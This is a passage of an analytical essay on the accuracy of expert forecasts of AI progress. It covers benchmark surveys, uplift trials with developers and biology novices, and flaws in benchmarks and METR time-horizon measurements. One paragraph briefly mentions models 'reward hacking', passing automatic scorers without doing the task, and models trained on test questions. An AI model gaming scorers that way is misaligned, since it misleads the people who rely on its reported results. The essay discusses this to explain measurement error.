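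| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
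| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The SWE-bench forecast was 7 percentage points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the final score was 66.3%, but the forecast was nearly 13 points below the corrected score.

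The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. Combined, the forecasts were almost exactly right. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, whereas o3 scored at most about 19% in Epoch's tests, which were used to judge the forecasts.

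Respondents who had not seen the news about o3 worked from an outdated baseline, and so did some who forecast SWE-bench. The organisers updated the reference figures only several weeks after the survey opened. The median SWE-bench forecast was still too high, even though an old baseline should have pulled forecasts down. Some respondents expected AI companies to tune their models for that benchmark, and others expected scores to rise quickly towards the ceiling, as they often do once they start to climb.

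On Cybench, some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because an AI system that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. Others seem to have judged that the tasks were hard without extrapolating from the trend in scores.

### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with the year's total, which is much lower for a fast-growing company. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

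The outdated baseline was a bigger problem. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to the year-end total gives about $21.8 billion, so the old figure could account for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of nearly 4.8.

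Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did. These figures are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem, because only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges and they were all forecasting the same few outcomes. The 149 ranges for RE-Bench, for example, amount to a single test of the group.

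Three other questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in particular areas. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

### Who answered the AI Digest survey

The respondents were self-selected, and AI Digest reached them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are unusual even among people who work on AI.

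In the survey, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. This only partly tests whether people who expect fast progress forecast better in a year of fast progress. About 80% of the later group expected the machines by 2040, so the comparison is weak evidence of how real sceptics would have done.

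The same crowd overestimated public concern. It expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### The panel's forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this kind of self-selection, at least in its invitations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute sought out the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. The 339 experts answer surveys roughly once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. They often give 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median, so the institute can later check their ranges too.

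In one of the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, was more optimistic than most, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. His forecast for 2026 was still too low, since the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026, it was 3 points below his forecast for 2030.

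The forecast and the result are not perfectly comparable because the benchmark changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If many of those errors were wrong answers in the answer key, even a flawless system would have scored well below 94% on the version the panel had in mind. The update does not explain the whole miss, though, because the score had been climbing quickly before it.

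The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, proved too low even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed.

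A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, which makes the gap between forecast and result less dramatic. The experts had in effect forecast about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Before that, the leading models had each solved one problem, but different ones, and together they had solved three. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be about eight of the 15 problems. That is far above the forecast, but on a set this small, a few more correct answers change the score a lot.

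The forecasters also disagreed more than the medians suggest. About 23% of the experts expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro. These people were closer to the truth than the medians were, and the institute says it looks forward to learning who they were and what else they believe. It does not appear to have published a full accuracy report on the panel yet, so the broadest scoring so far is Todd's, and he chose which questions to include.

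At least one of Todd's verdicts is premature. He writes that most forecasters expected a time horizon of 3 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and that AI passed this in April. But the panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR's figure for Mythos was only 3.1 hours. He also discusses a Millennium Prize Problem that AI appears to have solved in September 2026, but notes that validation could take several years, so forecasts about it can't be scored yet.

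### Do experts always underestimate AI?

Much of this record supports the claim. Forecasts were too low for MATH and MMLU in 2022, for the tournament's benchmarks, for Cybench and OSWorld, and for both of the panel's benchmarks. AI company revenue also exceeded forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

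One reason to expect forecasts to be too low is that the best score on a fixed benchmark can rise but never fall, and researchers build benchmarks out of tasks that current systems fail. A cautious forecast near today's score can therefore only be too low. Todd adds that he misjudged how scores grow when they start near zero. On a steady trend, he writes, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can come just before a large one.

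Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress. The Hypermind forecasters did so on altered images, Steinhardt slightly overestimated MATH scores in 2023, and the AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores. A staff analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

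Some prominent forecasts also overestimated the overall pace of progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, which they later revised to about 75%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

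The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them have a common cause. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the tournament. The 2022 MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, and the 2023 results on both benchmarks relied on GPT-4. FrontierMath appears in both the AI Digest survey and the panel. Many of the later gains probably came from the same change, the arrival of models like o3 that work through a problem at length before answering. On a rough count, the dozen or so low forecasts reflect perhaps three or four separate surprises.

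Each of the four AI outcomes in the tournament was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give evidence favouring the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise about language models, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, and counting the same surprise as several results does not make up for that lack.

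Raising every expert forecast to correct for the tendency to forecast too low would have helped only slightly in the AI Digest survey. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts were too low by 6.55 points on average, and the typical miss in either direction was 10.1 points. Adding 6.55 points to all four forecasts, which nobody could have known to do beforehand, would have reduced the typical miss only to 9.75 points. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but those for SWE-bench and FrontierMath would have got worse by almost as much.

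## How well do experts predict what AI does for the people who use it?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. But a benchmark score describes what an AI system does by itself, and many decisions depend on how much more people achieve with the system than without it, which researchers call "uplift".

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly determines who may use AI, or for which tasks. Without randomisation, a difference in results might only reflect the kind of people who choose to use AI. The organisers of two such trials collected forecasts before the results came in, and in both trials the forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did.

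### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools made 16 developers faster at work on large open-source projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, that took about two hours each. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

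The developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. Outside experts expected larger reductions, with 34 economists predicting 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and correcting for that gives an estimated slowdown of 19%. The plausible range is 2% to 39%. Even with a 2% slowdown, the developers' forecast would be off by 26 percentage points.

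The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. But they were wrong about whether AI would save time, and after the study they still thought it had saved them 20% of their time.

The outside experts knew how the study worked and what kind of projects it covered, but they had little financial reason to think hard. They were forecasting a ratio in which 1 meant AI made no difference. Most could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, and the payment fell with the square of the error, so being off by 0.2 reduced it by only $2.

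Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the large size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. Neither condition holds for someone starting a small program from scratch, so AI may not slow that person down.

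METR (2025), which ran the trial, considered the slowdown much less robust than the finding that people are bad at estimating the speed-up from AI. The data support that ranking, since the forecasts would have been badly wrong even if AI had made no difference. But a trial of 16 developers doing one kind of work can't show that people always expect too much from AI.

In at least one trial, programmers underestimated how much AI helped them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which freelance programmers all wrote the same small web server. Those with an AI assistant finished 56% faster but estimated their own gain at only about 35%. The task was short and self-contained, and the AI models' training data probably included many similar programs.

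### What the follow-up changed

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

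METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who did other work while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

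A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

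The follow-up makes it unsafe to say that AI slows experienced developers down today. But it doesn't make the original forecasts more accurate, because they were about the tools of early 2025. A 24% saving is within the range for the returning developers, but so is no saving, and 24% is outside the range for the new developers.

METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The two measures differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual, even though it adds little to the project.

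Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

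The respondents also forecast that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Asking them again next year would be a poor test of that forecast, because it would only compare one belief with another. In the 2025 trial, the time savings developers expected and those they remembered were both wrong, even though they differed by only four percentage points.

### Novices in the laboratory

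The other trial tested whether language models help beginners with biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to complete a set of practical tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of summer 2025. Neither group had a teacher or written instructions.

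Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to forecast these success rates. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups:

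| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with language models. At the forecast rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have succeeded, but only four did. Even the superforecasters' 16% would have meant about 12, so chance probably doesn't explain the error.

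Whether the forecasters were wrong about uplift is less clear. Their overall medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3. With only nine successes in the trial, the plausible range for the true multiple runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead.

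The other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in success rates of 69% against 55%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the main one proved too weak to detect a modest effect, so it deserves less weight than one fixed in advance.

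The superforecasters predicted the success rates much more accurately than the experts, but were further off on how much language models would multiply them. They expected the rate to double, while the virologists' medians imply a multiple of only 1.3, which is nearer to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what a group believed, however, and in percentage points the superforecasters expected the smaller gain, 8 points against 10. Parry and colleagues also found that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists' biggest mistake was about beginners rather than AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

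Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. METR's developers did not lose confidence in AI as they used it, perhaps because a lost half-hour is easier to overlook than a failed experiment.

### How the forecasters revised their views of risk

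Before the results came out, the forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

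This is a small revision for people who had overestimated the success rate fivefold, but it may be reasonable. The definition includes accidents at professional laboratories, which have little to do with beginners using chatbots. A forecaster who thought AI contributed only a small part of the total risk had little reason to change their forecast.

The forecasters treated this kind of trial as relevant. When they considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% succeeded without them, their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

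### A threshold that experts expected after 2030

Forecasts in an earlier study of the same risk were wrong in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

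Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. Because the experts attached so much risk to this threshold, the researchers checked whether language models had reached it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that they already had. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey, so most of the forecasts were at least five years too late.

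Taken literally, their forecasts mean that the risk was now 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters in the laboratory trial after o3's result was public, they still gave a median of 0.3% before learning the trial's outcome. These forecasters were a different sample, and their question covered a slightly wider set of events, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, experts' forecasts of how much a future result would alarm them may be a poor guide to how they react when it arrives. Reacting less than they forecast can be reasonable, because a test that AI passes years before anyone expected may have been a weaker sign of danger than it seemed.

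The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% with stronger protections on AI models and mandatory checks by companies that sell synthetic genetic material.

### The same models on written problems

Language models from the same period helped novices far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

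The study has several weaknesses. It had 57 participants, and the ten who answered the written questions alternated between conditions on a fixed schedule rather than a random one. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A small gain also looks large when it is expressed as a multiple of a very low score. On some of the tests, participants must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Someone who guesses on each of four statements has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right, so a group without help may score close to zero.

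Even so, the contrast with the laboratory results is hard to dismiss, because both studies gave novices models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models raised accuracy about fourfold on written tasks, but in the laboratory even the highest plausible estimate of the improvement was less than threefold.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

The most convincing explanation is that forecasters assume too direct a link between the answers a model can give and what its user can do. A benchmark can test whether a model can explain how to fix a failed experiment, but not whether a beginner can describe the failure properly or has steady enough hands to carry out the advice. The developers faced a similar problem, because much of what mattered about their projects was unwritten and unavailable to the AI. If this is right, experts can underestimate a model's next benchmark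 score and still overestimate how much the model will help users.

Users may also fail to use the models well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, language models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a picture of their work. But Hong and colleagues checked one task and found no clear sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were more likely to succeed, so better habits might not have helped much.

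The age of the models is a good reason not to apply these results to 2026, but it doesn't explain the forecasting errors. The outside experts in the developer trial were forecasting the effect of early-2025 tools, the forecasters in the laboratory trial were asked about mid-2025 models, and both groups were wrong about those systems.

The small size of the trials explains part of the pattern. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real gain of 40%, and perhaps a doubling, but if the true success rate had been 27%, an observed rate of 5% would have been extremely unlikely. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap in the developer trial, though a different group of developers might well have been faster with AI.

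Two trials are also very few to base a general rule on. Lobentanzer adds evidence from medicine, where Microsoft advertised an AI note-taking tool as saving doctors five minutes per patient visit. A trial with 238 doctors found no statistically significant reduction in time spent on notes with that tool. But the claim came from the company selling the tool, it covered more than note-taking, and doctors in the trial used their AI tools in only about a third of visits. This comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well independent experts forecast.

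The superforecasters' lower forecasts had made them less accurate on AI benchmarks in 2022, but made them more accurate on success rates in the laboratory. That could happen even if they had no special insight into either and were just more cautious about new technology.

### What the trials cannot show about 2026 models

The developer trial measured tools that are now more than a year old, and its follow-up lost many of the people who rely on AI most, so neither can show how much a 2026 model speeds up a typical developer. The laboratory trial can't show what newer models would do for beginners, and it didn't test trained scientists. The study on written problems also used older models, and good written answers don't show that anyone could carry them out.

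One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR, warns that the trial may have understated what even the 2025 models could do outside the study, because some people need longer than eight weeks to learn to use AI well and other companies may build better tools around a model after its release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a new trial every six months or so. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though he expects later ones to be faster.

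Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for such repeats. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with language models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a gap of about one participant in a group of 77. The forecasters agreed this closely even though most of them had just misjudged the 2025 result, but they had also seen one another's forecasts. A trial of the same size could show that 11% is far too low, but it could not confirm a small gain, because the difference between 11% and the 6.6% who succeeded without language models in 2025 is only about three people.

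## Is there enough evidence behind a forecast of AI capabilities?

Like the laboratory trial, forecasts of AI capabilities may rest on too few observations to support a strong conclusion. The public data behind these forecasts are mostly benchmark scores and time horizons.

### What a benchmark score depends on

People often quote a benchmark score as if it were a fixed property of a model, but one model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a score $Y$ with an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

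$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

$\theta$ is the ability of model $m$ at time $t$, which nobody can observe directly. The function $h$ turns that ability into a score on version $v$ of benchmark $b$. The score also depends on the prompts and agent software ($p$), the computing budget ($r$) and the scoring procedure ($j$), and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Agent software is the program that lets a model run commands, see the results and try again. Costa uses the equation to set out what has to stay the same before anyone can attribute a difference between two scores to the models, and doesn't calculate anything with it.

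METR (2026) moved its tests from one software system, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, and got different results on the same tasks. The time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Part of this is chance, since only o3 and GPT-4o showed statistically significant differences in their task scores. METR also changed the test itself by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. After both changes, GPT-5's time horizon was 55% higher and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% lower, although the models were the same.

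Research that Costa reviews suggests that a fixed computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is, or change which of two models scores higher. Scores can also be wrong because models sometimes "reward hack", passing the automatic scorer without really doing the task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious attempts, which several reviewers then check and may rescore. Replacing one AI grader with another can also change the scores of identical answers. Differences like these may explain why OpenAI reported a higher FrontierMath score for o3 than Epoch AI did.

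Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. They also cite evidence that AI models have seen test questions during training, which can raise scores without improving ability. A forecaster who relies on a single benchmark may therefore have only about two years of useful scores, some of them inflated.

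### Two benchmarks with faulty problems

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults, each with automatic tests that check whether a proposed repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

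OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct repair could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast of 88%, which seemed 7 points too optimistic about AI, may therefore have been a score that no system could reach without cheating. The real ceiling is uncertain, because a faulty test may still accept some correct repairs, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

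Errors in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, make it hard to say how fast scores rose. The best score went from 40.7% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, but the correction came between the two and left 43 of the original 50 problems in the hardest tier. In the extreme case, if the errors had made the faulty 42% of problems impossible to get right, 40.7% on the old version would equal about 70% on the sound problems, and the rise would be 24 points instead of 53. The real rise is probably between those two figures. Separating progress from repairs to the test would require running the older models on the corrected version.

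### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum score, so testers can in principle keep using the same scale by adding longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software and AI research.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish the task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. When no human attempt has succeeded, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

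Next, the AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR then fits a curve that links the model's success to the human time. In an analysis from March 2026, METR (2026) gives the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The number $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because when $t = h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 80% time horizon follows from the same two numbers:

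$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026, $h$ was about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. These values give an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes. If $\beta$ were 1 and $h$ were the same, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon can also have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular 12-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon in METR's original measurement, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

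### Few long tasks, and fewer with measured times

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of those 31. The previous version had only 14 tasks that long, but METR had measured human times for six of them.

The estimated times are rough. METR compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours could easily take a typical professional only four hours.

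The first version already had few tasks in the range that mattered most. According to *how to game the metr plot*, only 14 of its tasks were between one and four hours long, which is roughly where the best models of 2025 were.

METR publishes wide intervals with its results, but people who quote its chart often omit them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. No task in the test was longer than 30 hours, so the top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task.

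The shallow curve makes this worse. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, doubling a task's length lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%, so a few extra successes on long tasks can move the horizon by hours. When METR left out the 34 tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which this model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

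The published intervals also treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

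The growth rate was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation. This partly answers the objection in Witkin's *Against the METR graph* that the people who set the human times are a very small and biased sample. If they are twice as slow as typical experts on every task, all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the growth rate stays the same. A bias that changes with task length would change the doubling time, however. This could happen if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) similarly warns that wrong estimates for the long tasks could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

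Human time may also be a poor unit for measuring difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee puts the horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at 4 minutes and that of o1 (December 2024) at 40. Much of that tenfold rise was in the range where extra human minutes added little difficulty.

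All of this concerns software and related work. METR reports in its note that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

In May 2026, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This limits how governments can use the data. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers reassess their plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, but a test with no task over 30 hours can't show whether AI can do this yet.

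On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The longer tasks should help to measure stronger models, but forecasts made before the update could be based only on the earlier data.

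### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Its software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the short tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

For weak models, the mistake instead made the horizon slightly too short. Together, the two errors made progress look a little faster than the data justified. A 20% error is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but anyone who had treated the old values as exact had to revise their conclusions even though no new tests had been run.

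Other choices matter more. METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. The model's 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, so removing them made it drop more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the human times might lower the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that it is very unsure of this. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the estimate, but they generally keep it inside the published interval, and counting failed human attempts would raise it. For this model, the data support a range of several hours to a few days much better than a single figure of 12 hours.

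### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support the analysis he had planned. His audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, and 27 are closed.

He wanted to know how capability rises with the amount of computation used in training. He needed systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon, but found only seven. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon from METR. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had time horizons, but only eight had compute estimates.

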